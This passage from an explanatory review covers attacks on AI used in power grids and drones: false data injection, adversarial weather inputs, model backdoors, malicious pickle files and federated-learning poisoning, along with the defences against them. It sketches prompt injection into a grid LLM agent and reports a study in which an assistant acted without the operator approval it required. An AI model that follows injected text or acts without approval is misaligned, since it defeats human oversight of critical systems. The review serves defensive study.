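which holds exactly when a has the form Hc. In the three-bus grid it reduces to a₁ − a₂ + a₃ = 0. Their attack is a form of projected gradient descent that changes only the readings the attacker controls and keeps every change within this constraint.

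The table shows the share of altered sets that the detector still caught. The ranges cover three step sizes.

| Readings the attacker controls | Ordinary detector | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 of 186 | 1–4% | 6–15% |
| 80 of 186 | 11–19% | 43–47% |
| 85 of 186 | 4–7% | 61–64% |
| 90 of 186 | 4–13% | 62–69% |

The attacker in these tests is very strong, with full knowledge of the detector and control of at least 40% of the readings. The adjustment that fooled the detector was also large, at least about half the size of the false data that finally reached the estimator and in some tests nearly the same size. That may not matter to an attacker who only wants to cause confusion, but one who needs a particular error, for instance to move the electricity price at one location, could end up with a very different error.

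Adversarial training still missed at least 30% of the attacks, which is a stronger objection than its training time. Li and colleagues consider it impractical because it raised the training time from 10 seconds to 650. Eleven minutes is hardly an obstacle for a grid operator, although larger grids would take longer. Defensive distillation gave detection rates from about 1% to 58%. A separate network meant to recognise adversarial readings failed to learn the task, because those readings satisfy the same constraint as ordinary false data and the two were hard to tell apart.

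Li and colleagues' own proposal is to insert zeros before and after the readings, in numbers that change at random each time, so that the attacker can't predict which input of the network will receive which reading. With ten extra inputs there are 11 possible positions, so an attack that works for only one of them should fail ten times in 11. Detection of such attacks improved considerably, but the detection rate for ordinary false data fell to about 95%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise over many positions at once, as designers of adversarial stickers do to cope with changing viewpoints, but they didn't test such an attack.

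A follow-up study, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (Riva, Hoque and colleagues, 2023), tested a revised version of the padding on grids with 14 to 300 buses. The tests used random noise, a single perturbation applied to many sets of readings, and repeated Gaussian noise, but still no attack designed to get past the padding.

### Readings that agree too well

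More recent attacks use neural networks to generate the false readings. The attacker doesn't need H, and instead trains a network on past readings from the grid to produce complete sets that look like them. In an October 2026 preprint, *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu found a flaw in three such generators.

The flaw comes from the generators' training, which penalises the squared difference between generated and real readings. This penalty is lowest when a generator produces the average of all the readings that would fit the situation. Averaging preserves the pattern of power flows but removes the random errors of individual meters, which cannot be predicted from the input. In the three-bus grid, the first and third flows should add up to the second. Readings from real meters with a typical error of 0.01 would miss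 that sum by about 0.017, while generated readings would match it almost perfectly.

The usual test misses this because it flags only values of J that are too high. Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit to also flag readings that agree suspiciously well. They used simulated AC grids and set both limits from normal readings alone, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate.

| Grid | Median J, normal readings | Median J, generated readings | Caught by usual test | Caught by two-sided test |
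|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 40.2 | 1.9–10.0 | 1–5% | 89–93% |
| 118-bus | 354.7 | 8.0–16.0 | 2–5% | 99% |

The test needs almost no extra computation, since the control centre already computes J. A false alarm on one set of readings in 20 would be too many for a control room, but on the 118-bus grid the gap is wide enough for a much stricter limit. An alarm at J below 200 would almost never sound for normal readings under the paper's noise model, and would still catch more than half of the attacks. The advantage shrinks when meter errors are correlated or do not follow a normal distribution. With such errors, the two-sided test caught 70 to 88% of attacks from one generator on the 14-bus grid.

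An attacker's obvious response is to add noise to the generated readings. Liu, Wu and Liu leave attacks adapted to their two-sided test for future work, but they did check one shortcut, stopping the generator's training early. This leaves larger errors in the generator's output, but the errors varied so much that the two-sided test still caught at least 73% of attacks whenever the usual test caught almost none.

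Adding deliberate noise should work much better for the attacker. If the noise matches the errors of the real meters, J follows nearly the same distribution as for genuine readings, shifted upwards by any inconsistency in the generated measurements. Under the paper's noise model, and assuming the median values of J in the table are typical, the two-sided test would catch only about 6 to 9% of attacks on the 118-bus grid and 6 to 21% on the 14-bus grid, compared with the 5% of normal readings it flags by design.

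The attacker has to get the amount of noise right. On the 118-bus grid, noise more than about 7% too strong or too weak would usually push J outside the limits. On the 14-bus grid the margin is about 20%, so the test becomes stricter as the grid grows. The attacker could try to estimate meter errors from past readings, but would have to separate them from real changes in demand. The two-sided test therefore detects false measurements with poorly matched noise and makes convincing ones harder to generate, but it doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

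It also does nothing against the original 2009 attack, because adding Hc to genuine readings leaves their noise in place and doesn't change J. Since this attacker can replace every reading, replaying a genuine old set should also get past the test, as it mostly did with the water-plant detectors. The attacker can't freely choose what an old set shows, but could search the archive for one that suits their purpose.

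### Simulated grids and a real blackout

All of these results come from simulations of standard test grids. The versions with 9 to 118 buses represent parts of a network in the American Midwest in the early 1960s, and the 300-bus version dates from 1993. Standard grids let everyone run the same test, but the simulated readings arrive complete and on time, and the connections between buses stay fixed. Frequent changes in a real grid would make H harder to steal and keep up to date. They would also make detection harder, because a detector trained on an earlier layout might raise an alarm whenever a crew took a line out of service.

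The studies also examine only wrong estimates and missed alarms, not whether these lead to blackouts. Liu, Ning and Reiter note that experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. That safeguard would weaken if learned control software acted on the estimate without a person checking it first.

Li and colleagues, and Liu and Shu, both mention the attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 as evidence that well-resourced attackers exist. The attack does show this, but the attackers used a much simpler method. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, several people remotely operated circuit breakers at three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes. They used the companies' existing remote-administration tools or control software over remote connections, and the companies believe the attackers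 had obtained valid login details beforehand. About 225,000 customers lost power.

The attackers also wiped computers, disabled communication devices at substations and scheduled backup power supplies to disconnect, apparently to slow the recovery. CISA based this account mainly on interviews and could not independently examine the technical evidence. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* summarises an industry investigation that found the attackers had explored the network for about six months and the outage lasted several hours.

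A detector for false data would not have helped, because the attack didn't depend on false readings. CISA recommends conventional measures, such as limiting remote access, requiring more than a password and using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

Someone who can open the breakers has little reason to spend months learning H to cause a blackout. False readings make more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, for example to profit from distorted prices or to conceal that a line has failed. Such an attack could go unnoticed for a long time, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for blackouts.

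## Power grids: forecasting, control and advice by AI

State estimation describes a grid as it is now. Operators also have to plan for tomorrow's demand, choose which equipment to repair first and decide what to do if a line fails. They increasingly use AI for this work, though it seldom acts on the transmission grid without a person in between.

### What grid operators use AI for

Forecasting demand is one of the oldest uses of AI in power grids, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* traces it back to early neural networks. ERCOT manages power for more than 27 million Texas customers. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists machine-learning applications in both operations and planning, with benefits for areas including real-time decisions, demand response and equipment maintenance. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine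 Learning Curves* that ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning, in which engineers work out how a new power plant or data centre would affect the grid.

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 to study how machine learning affects the people who run power grids. Its report covers problems such as data overload and the mental load on operators, which suggests that they mainly want help with their decisions.

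RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault can mean opening a switch, so monitoring and control can overlap. AI has more direct control at the edges of the grid, where RAND describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings and others that shift electricity use to cheaper hours. Language models are further removed from the equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, say these models are typically used in business networks.

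### Attacking a forecast through the weather

Large power plants can take hours to start, so operators schedule them a day ahead from a demand forecast. Demand depends on temperature, which the forecasting model often gets from an outside weather service. An attacker can therefore distort the forecast without breaking into the utility's network, by altering the temperature data at the weather service or on its way to the utility.

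Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three neural networks on about two years of hourly Swiss demand and day-ahead temperature forecasts for several cities. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde T} \; \gamma f(\tilde T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde T_k - T_k| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } k$$

T is the list of true temperature inputs, T̃ is the altered list, and f is the forecast demand. Setting γ to 1 lowers the forecast, and setting it to −1 raises it. The limit ε keeps each change small enough to look plausible.

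The study tested both kinds of black-box attack. In one, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model trained on past data, then uses it against the real model. In the other, the attacker queries the real model with one temperature slightly raised and then slightly lowered, to estimate which direction does more harm.

When the attacker could change temperatures by up to 4°F (2.2°C), the average forecast error rose from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%. A change of only 1°F moved the forecast by over 500 MW at some hours, when demand was typically between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The 1.6% error already includes ordinary mistakes in weather forecasts, but those partly cancel out, while the attacker's changes all push the forecast in the same direction.

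Both methods depend on access that an attacker may not have. The substitute model was trained on the same data as the real one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other data could weaken the attack. Querying the model is realistic mainly where a company sells forecasts as a service. However, a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), found that the query method did about as well as a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model.

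### From a wrong forecast to disconnected customers

Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators. Forecasts that were too high made the operator start unnecessary plants. On some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. If that extra cost is a daily total, the day's cost rose by roughly 17 to 21%.

Forecasts that were too low left too few generators running. When the attack changed temperature inputs by up to 4°F, the simulated operator had to disconnect some customers on 27 to 31% of days in a ten-week test. On 86 to 90% of days, demand changed faster than the scheduled generators could follow. Chen and colleagues do not report these percentages for days without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the second problem the attack caused.

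The outages also depend on an unusually small reserve. The simulated operator kept spare capacity equal to 3% of forecast demand, or 240 MW for a forecast of 8,000 MW. The seven generators averaged 1,700 MW each, so the reserve couldn't have covered the sudden loss of a typical one. Real operators generally keep enough reserve to replace their largest unit. In one of the study's examples, the forecast was more than 1,000 MW too low and a 1,500 MW generator stayed off. A reserve large enough to replace that generator could probably have covered the gap, but little would have been left if another generator had failed the same afternoon.

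Control room operators also have more chances to correct the error than the simulation allowed. They can notice in the morning that demand is running above the forecast, then bring on fast-starting plants or import power. But the simulation ignored transmission line limits, and Chen and colleagues expect that these would make the damage worse.

If supply still falls short, the grid's frequency drops below normal. Generators with spare capacity respond automatically within seconds. If that isn't enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. These devices respond to the frequency, so false weather data can't affect how they work. A manipulated forecast is therefore much more likely to cost money, or at worst to cause a limited outage, than to bring down a whole grid.

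### Agents that switch lines

Operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line by changing the grid's connections so that power takes other routes. The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions test whether reinforcement-learning agents can do this on simulated grids. One such grid has 36 substations and 59 lines. Each line can be on or off, which alone gives 2⁵⁹ combinations, or about 580 million billion. A scenario runs for up to 864 five-minute steps, or three days. An agent that does nothing scores 0 when there is no attack, and perfect operation scores 100.

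*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) added an opponent that receives the same information as the agent and can disconnect a line at any step. The two have opposite goals, which in general form gives

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\omega} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

where π is the agent's policy, ω is the opponent's, r_t is the agent's reward at step t and γ (unrelated to the γ above) discounts later rewards. The aim was to train agents that could cope with the loss of any single line, a standard requirement for real grids. To keep the competition manageable, the designers let the opponent disconnect only lines subject to maintenance. An agent trained this way gets no practice against that opponent at losing the other lines, though a storm or a saboteur could take out any of them.

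*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) tested three leading agents from the 2020 competitions, including two winners, against random and learned opponents. Random opponents test how an agent handles chance outages, while learned opponents look for the outages that most degrade its performance. The opponents could attack every 50 steps, or about every four hours, which is far more often than most lines fail. The study also adversarially trained one of the winning agents and tested it against four opponents. Such training exposes an agent to a wider range of outages, but does not guarantee that it will withstand an opponent with a different strategy.

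These tests are also more about surviving outages than about attacks on AI. An attacker who can disconnect lines, as in Ukraine, doesn't need to fool a learned controller. An attack on the agent itself would alter its observations, for example with false meter data that passes the residual test. The agent might then choose an action that suits the false data but not the actual state of the grid.

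The three-bus grid from the previous section shows how much harm one such action could do. Bus 3 draws 0.8 units of power, 0.5 directly from bus 1 and 0.3 through bus 2. Suppose each line can safely carry 0.6. If the agent disconnects the direct line, all 0.8 has to arrive from bus 2, and the line from bus 1 to bus 2 has to carry 0.7. Both lines are overloaded. When a protection relay disconnects the line from bus 2 to bus 3, bus 3 loses power entirely.

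The relay has prevented damage to the line but turned an overload into an outage. On a larger grid, the power would move to other lines, which could overload in turn. Ordinary software could have calculated the new flows and rejected the action beforehand, but only with accurate readings. A person can also review one switching plan every five minutes, but not several a second.

### Language models that advise engineers

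US agencies are now testing language models for grid work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for such models in power systems. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are evaluating tools that could advise operators during hurricanes, wildfires and attacks. Both the laboratory and the Department of Energy treat invented facts as an obstacle. The department warns that an invented fact in C2E2, a tool that helps utilities locate cyberattacks, could mean a missed attack or a false alarm.

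*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models on 200 questions about power systems, without letting them run calculations or look anything up. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task (40 questions each) | All ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating electrical quantities | 31% | 60% |
| Describing how a network is connected | 30% | 70% |
| Checking operating limits | 22% | 62.5% |
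| Recognising false premises | 55% | 87.5% |
| Recognising missing information | 59% | 87.5% |

The overall average of 39% is a poor guide to the performance a utility could expect, because six of the ten models are small enough to run on modest hardware. GPT-5.4, the best of the ten, scored 73.5%, and newer models would probably do better. But even GPT-5.4 made mistakes on over a third of the questions about operating limits, where an error could lead an operator to miss an overload. Together, the ten models mishandled 59% of the questions that lacked essential information.

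Chowdhury and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 verified information about the networks, which raised its score on questions about how they were connected from 70% to 97.5%. This gain overstates the practical benefit, because 30 of the 40 questions relied on the model's memory of standard test grids, and no control room should depend on a model to remember how its grid is connected. On the ten questions that already included the connections, the score rose only from nine to ten.

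Access to calculation software also helped GPT-5.4 in a separate test, where it had to choose where to place small generators on a local network. It found the best placement in 20% of cases alone and in 70% when it could use the software to test ten proposals over five rounds, which took a median of more than seven minutes. A simple search program, also limited to ten tests, found the best placement in only 35% of cases, but its answers were on average almost as close to the optimum as GPT-5.4's, and it took 0.024 seconds. At that speed, a program could test all 2,278 options in the largest cases within seconds. A language model is a poor replacement for this kind of software, though it may be useful for choosing the right program and explaining the result.

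A language model can also choose the wrong tool. In *Grid-Mind*, Shamseldein (2026) tested a language-model agent for connection studies, which chose the right tool in 84% of 50 scenarios. The wrong tool can return an accurate answer to a different question, which is harder to notice than an impossible number. *RestoreBench* (2026) tested seven models on repairing grid simulations that had failed to reach a solution. Models with tools generally did better than plain chatbots, but adding more agents often raised the cost without consistently improving the results. The benchmark ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

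*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests agents on finding pairs of failures that would overload a 39-bus grid, and scores the evidence they give as well as their answers. Scoring the evidence is sensible for a control room, where an operator has to decide whether to trust a result.

### Injected instructions and unchecked advice

Most of these tests involve unintentional mistakes. Grid-Mind might also be open to attack, because it reads connection requests written in ordinary language by applicants who have a financial interest in the result. An applicant could add text telling the model to skip an unfavourable study. Attackers could insert instructions into outage notices and maintenance reports in the same way. A false statement in a report may be enough, without any instruction, if the model accepts it as fact.

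The consequences depend on what the model can do. When Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) removed the control layer around an assistant for a simulated Greek grid, the assistant acted without permission in all 45 runs that required an operator's approval (*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*).

If the model can only advise, its errors affect the grid through the operator's decisions. Suppose it wrongly predicts that losing a certain line would cause no overload. The operator leaves the generators as they are, and no overload occurs until that line fails, perhaps days later. Conventional software would normally flag the danger before then, so the wrong prediction does harm only if the operator trusts the model over that software or no longer checks the software's display.

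Better models may make this more likely. An assistant that was wrong half the time would be useless, and nobody would rely on it. If an operator asks 40 questions per shift and 97.5% of the answers are correct, the assistant makes an average of one error per shift. After a few weeks of finding almost nothing wrong, many people would check less carefully.

### When many utilities share a supplier

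Neighbouring utilities can share reserves because their forecast errors partly cancel out. Suppose ten utilities each have 2,000 MW of demand and a typical forecast error of 32 MW, or 1.6%. If the errors are independent, the typical combined error is about 100 MW. If the utilities all use one vendor's model and it makes them err in the same direction, the combined error is 320 MW. An attack that lowers every forecast by 10% leaves them 2,000 MW short in total, which is more than most single power plants produce. Real forecast errors are already somewhat correlated because neighbours have similar weather, but a shared model would also give an attacker a single target.

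Using different models doesn't remove this risk if they all use the same weather service. The models may also be adapted from the same foundation model. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes "grid foundation models", which researchers train on voltages, power and frequency under a wide range of conditions. If many utilities adapted the same one, an attack built against one version might transfer to the others.

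Utilities are already moving toward outside AI suppliers. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a forecasting partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility. It also lists a New York audit that warns of "growing dependency" in utilities' use of AI.

Control at the edges of the grid may be a greater concern, because it affects demand directly. RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI-controlled heating and cooling in buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. If operators rely on those reserves, a faulty or malicious update from one vendor could remove them when they are needed. Thousands of buildings switching on their heating at once would affect the grid's frequency much as the loss of a large generator would, and automatic controls would have only seconds to respond.

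Using many different systems has risks too. In another set of RAND simulations, overall grid performance began to decline as more operators adopted AI, because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected decisions. A shared model might make operators more predictable to one another but also make them fail together. The simulations included no attacker, so they don't show which risk is larger. A utility can reduce both risks by keeping its own simple forecast, built on different weather data, and having a person investigate when it differs from the AI forecast.

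## Attacks through training data, suppliers and captured equipment

Some attackers tamper with the data or files that go into a supplier's model, long before it receives any input from the field. Utilities that share the supplier then all receive the compromised model. Other attackers wait until a device is lost or stolen and extract the model from it.

A model for a drone or a car usually passes through six stages. Engineers collect data, download a base model that someone else has trained, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own data. They then compress it to fit on a small chip, for example by rounding its numbers. Later they send updates to devices in the field. Eventually, some of those devices crash, are stolen or are scrapped.

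| Stage | Who could interfere | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Labelling contractors, owners of websites that host the data | Checksums of the original files, a second person checking labels |
| Base model | The publisher, or an intruder on the site that hosts the file | The publisher's digital signature, a search for backdoors |
| Fine-tuning | Staff, the cloud provider | Access logs, a second training run by another team |
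| Compression | The supplier of the conversion tool | Comparing both versions on the same inputs |
| Field updates | Anyone with the signing key or physical access | A signature check on the device |
| Loss or disposal | A finder, buyer or military opponent | Often nothing, unless someone keeps an inventory |

Checksums and signatures can detect changes made to a file after someone approved it, but not flaws it already had. If a supplier fine-tunes a base model that already has a backdoor, the supplier's signature on the result will still be valid. A separate gap arises if engineers test a model only before compressing it, because the drone will run the compressed file.

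Data collection is especially hard to supervise. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how large public datasets rely on files hosted on many websites. When a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and supply altered files to anyone who later downloads the dataset. The attacker may need to alter only a small share of the data. In one experiment the report cites, altering 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to survive later training.

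### A sticker that turns a stop sign into a speed limit

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find stop, speed limit and warning signs in photographs of American roads. They added a picture the size of a sticky note to some of the stop signs in the training data and labelled those signs as speed limit signs. They did this with three different pictures, training a separate network for each.

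| Network | Correct on clean signs, average | Correct on clean speed limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

For the physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

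A buyer would normally check the network on a set of test images. If a share q of them contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{test}} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

where A_clean and A_trigger are the network's accuracy without and with the trigger. With ordinary test images, q is close to zero. Even if one image in 1,000 happened to contain the trigger and the network got all of those wrong, the measured accuracy would fall by only 0.09 percentage points. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help. The tester would have to guess the trigger's shape, colour and position.

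The bomb network recognised clean speed limit signs 12 percentage points less often than the network without a backdoor, a weakness in the attack that the averages don't show. A buyer who compared the two networks on each sign type might have noticed the drop, but someone who already had a trustworthy network would have little reason to buy another.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. They took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network built on a clean base. With the trigger present, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network built on the clean base. When the researchers amplified the backdoor twentyfold before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the trigger and to 68.3% on clean signs.

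The backdoor therefore survived but was weaker, causing more errors rather than the specific error the attacker chose. The test also favoured the attacker, because the retraining did not change the earlier layers, which contained the neurons that respond to the trigger.

More recent attacks make a detector miss objects or report objects that are not there. According to *BadDet+* (2026), earlier methods had limited practical effect, partly because researchers had tested triggers only in fixed positions on an object. *DETOUR* (2026) cites newer work in which one trigger can cause several kinds of failure from any position.

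### A trigger in a radio signal

A trigger in radio data is much harder for a person to spot than a yellow square in a training image. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) uses a small rotation of the signal's phase as the trigger. It considers a receiver that accepts only one modulation, so an intruder benefits if the classifier mistakes a forbidden modulation for the permitted one.

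Their classifier had to tell 8PSK from 16-QAM. They rotated some of the 16-QAM examples in the public RadioML data by a fixed angle and labelled them as 8PSK. Altering 100 examples was enough to make the classifier mistake more than 90% of rotated 16-QAM signals for 8PSK at every noise level they report. They describe the 100 examples as 10% of all samples, but the dataset has 1,000 examples of each modulation at each noise level, so the 10% probably refers to one modulation. With 400 altered examples, the classifier was still almost as accurate on clean signals as one trained on clean data.

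The attacker needs access to the training data but not to the finished classifier. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu add that the attacker doesn't need to know the radio path either. That is less certain outside a dataset, because the rotation from a real path could undo the trigger or make a clean signal look like it carries the trigger.

The first of three defences added random rotations to the training data. This was meant to make a fixed rotation meaningless, but it cut accuracy on clean signals from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when the receiver also rotated incoming signals. The second, a statistical search for outliers, worked poorly when few examples were altered. The third grouped examples by the activity they caused in the network's last hidden layer, and separated clean from altered ones with over 98% accuracy. However, it relied on a second classifier trained on examples already marked as clean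 or altered. A defender wouldn't have those labels, so the result shows that altered examples leave a trace but not that a defender could find it.

### Model files that run code

The most common attack on public model files adds malicious instructions that run when the model is loaded, without changing the model's answers. Many developers share models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file contains instructions that the computer carries out while loading the model, so an attacker can add others. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found files on Hugging Face, the largest public model library, that steal passwords or give an outsider remote control of the computer.

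Safer formats exist, including one that stores only the model's numbers. But when Kellas and colleagues examined repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, about 45% still contained a pickle file, and 21% of all those examined had models in no other format. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that blocks unexpected instructions. The loader failed on at least one model in 15% of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled, and some software turns the restriction off to avoid such failures.

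Scanners are the other common protection. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that Hugging Face's scanner relies on lists of allowed and forbidden instructions, which can never be complete. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious files that got past two leading scanners. Their tool uses a library's source code to work out which instructions its models need, and blocks all others. It stopped all 84 malicious files in their test, some real and some made for the purpose, and slowed loading by under 3%. But it also blocked a fifth of the 252 harmless models. A carmaker that uses only a few models could convert them by hand, but a researcher who tries dozens a week might turn the tool off.

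An infected file mainly threatens the developer's computer. From there, an intruder may be able to alter training data or the next model, so a simple attack on one machine could put a backdoor in a whole fleet.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

*ShadowPickle* (2026) cites press reports of real incidents involving such files. Coverage from early 2024 described more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, and coverage from February 2025 described others that used damaged pickle files to avoid detection.

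Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that their detectors found no coordinated attack in models from public libraries. Since a backdoor is designed to stay unnoticed and the detectors are imperfect, this is only moderate evidence that none exist.

Some reported incidents also involve insiders. Reese and colleagues mention former Tesla engineers accused in 2019 of taking Autopilot code to a new employer, and a ByteDance intern accused of sabotaging model training by changing code. Neither allegation involved a backdoor, but both show that people with ordinary access can reach the files an attacker would need.

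In 2011, according to Shrestha and colleagues, a virus at Creech Air Force Base recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying Predator and Reaper drones. It spread on removable drives between networks that were supposed to be separate. The virus didn't affect an AI model, but a field update could bring a new model to an isolated drone in the same way. Such dependencies give armed forces a reason to seek control over their data, suppliers and models, as *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) recommends.

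### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A buyer who can't inspect the training has only the finished model to examine. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, tested methods for doing this. Some look for statistical oddities in the model's numbers. The more successful approach, called trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. In its basic form, it solves the following problem for each label t that an attacker might have chosen:

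$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_i L\big(\theta,\; (1-m)\,x_i + m\,p,\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here p is a pattern and m is a mask that sets where to paste it onto each clean image x_i. The first term is small when the model assigns label t to the patched images, and the second, with weight λ, penalises large patches. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the model probably contains a shortcut to that label.

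The programme measured backdoor detectors by their AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Trigger inversion scored 0.93 and 0.96 in two tests on object detectors, but only 0.71 on models that look for an intruder's control traffic in a network.

A detector with an AUC of 0.96 can still flag mostly clean models when backdoors are rare. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 88% of backdoored models while flagging 10% of clean ones. Half of the 288 street-sign networks in one of the programme's datasets had a backdoor. If the true share were one in 1,000, fewer than 1% of flagged models would have one. False alarms are a smaller problem for a company screening three candidate models, which can tolerate rejecting a clean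 one, than for an analyst who receives a thousand alarms a day.

False alarms also occur because some clean models accidentally learn shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. Better statistics won't remove this cause. An attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones. The distinction may not matter to a safety engineer, because a patch that hides pedestrians is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the weakness it exploits.

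The detectors did worse on attacks that differed from those they had trained on. In one test, four of them identified every backdoored language model. When the triggers worked less reliably, the worst of the four did little better than guessing, though this follow-up covered only 12 models. In a test on question-answering models, less reliable triggers barely affected detection. An attacker with many chances to show a trigger to a fleet might accept one that works only half the time.

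Object detectors raise a further problem, because one image can contain many objects and a backdoor may make the detector miss them. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that most defences assume one label per image. Of two defences made for detectors, it says that one fails unless the attack makes the detector mistake a particular type of object for another, and that the other works only on detectors with two processing stages. Backdoors can also sit in a network's structure instead of its weights, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites attacks designed to evade trigger inversion.

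Engineers may be unable to remove a backdoor even after they find it. On street-sign networks, simple pruning, which deletes parts of the network, left the trigger working 24% of the time and reduced clean models to 51% accuracy. The best method reported for the same test cut the trigger's success to 7% and kept 98% accuracy on clean models. It had learned from hundreds of networks known to be clean or backdoored, a collection few buyers have. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved.

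### One model trained by many devices

Drone operators or substations may want a common model without handing over their recordings. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server. In the simplest version, the server averages them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

where Δ_i is the change from participant i. The server never sees the data, so it can't check the labels, and anyone who controls one participant can submit whatever change they like.

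Suppose nine uncompromised drones submit increases to one parameter, spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, and a tenth drone, controlled by an attacker, submits −10. The average change falls from 1.0 to −0.1, so the parameter decreases instead of increasing. Robust averaging replaces the mean with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median, which is 0.975 here.

The attacker can respond by submitting 0.8, which looks like an honest value and moves the median just as far. Each shift is only 0.025, but after 40 rounds they add up to a full honest step. Normally the honest drones would correct the drift, because the model would perform worse on their own data. They can't correct a backdoor that way, because their data never contains the trigger.

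Robust averaging can also discard useful changes to the shared model. If only one drone in ten has flown over snow, its changes look as unusual as an attacker's. A substation beside a steelworks has the same problem, so the shared model may perform worst where conditions are unusual. The method also assumes that attackers control fewer than half the participants, which is false if every participant installs the same malicious update. If participants encrypt their changes for privacy, so that the server receives only the total, the server can't compute a median by the usual method.

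Gu and colleagues cite an early experiment by Shen and colleagues in a related setting, where many users send disguised features to a central classifier. Poisoning 10% of the training data made the classifier mislabel a chosen class 99% of the time. A test on clean data would miss a backdoor, but Gu and colleagues note that it would have exposed this attack, because the classifier failed on the chosen class all the time.

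### When a device falls into the wrong hands

An opponent who recovers a drone can also obtain the data and any AI model stored on it. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes how drones keep flight logs, waypoints and telemetry in onboard memory or on a removable card. A drone that recognises objects without a radio link must also carry its model. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone to GPS jamming and spoofing, but the incident doesn't show that anyone has extracted a model from a captured aircraft.

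Someone who has the device can extract its model in several ways. They can read the file from storage, read the memory while the model is running, or measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which has worked in the laboratory on simple networks. They can also make a copy without opening the device, by showing it thousands of images and training another model on its responses. Unlike a cloud service, a captured drone can't report suspicious queries to its owner.

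An attacker who extracts the model can mount a white-box attack instead of a black-box one, and can do so against the whole fleet if every drone carries the same file. The FlyTrap umbrella results suggest that this could make attacks more reliable, since the pattern built for a known tracker worked in every trial and the one that fooled commercial drones worked less consistently.

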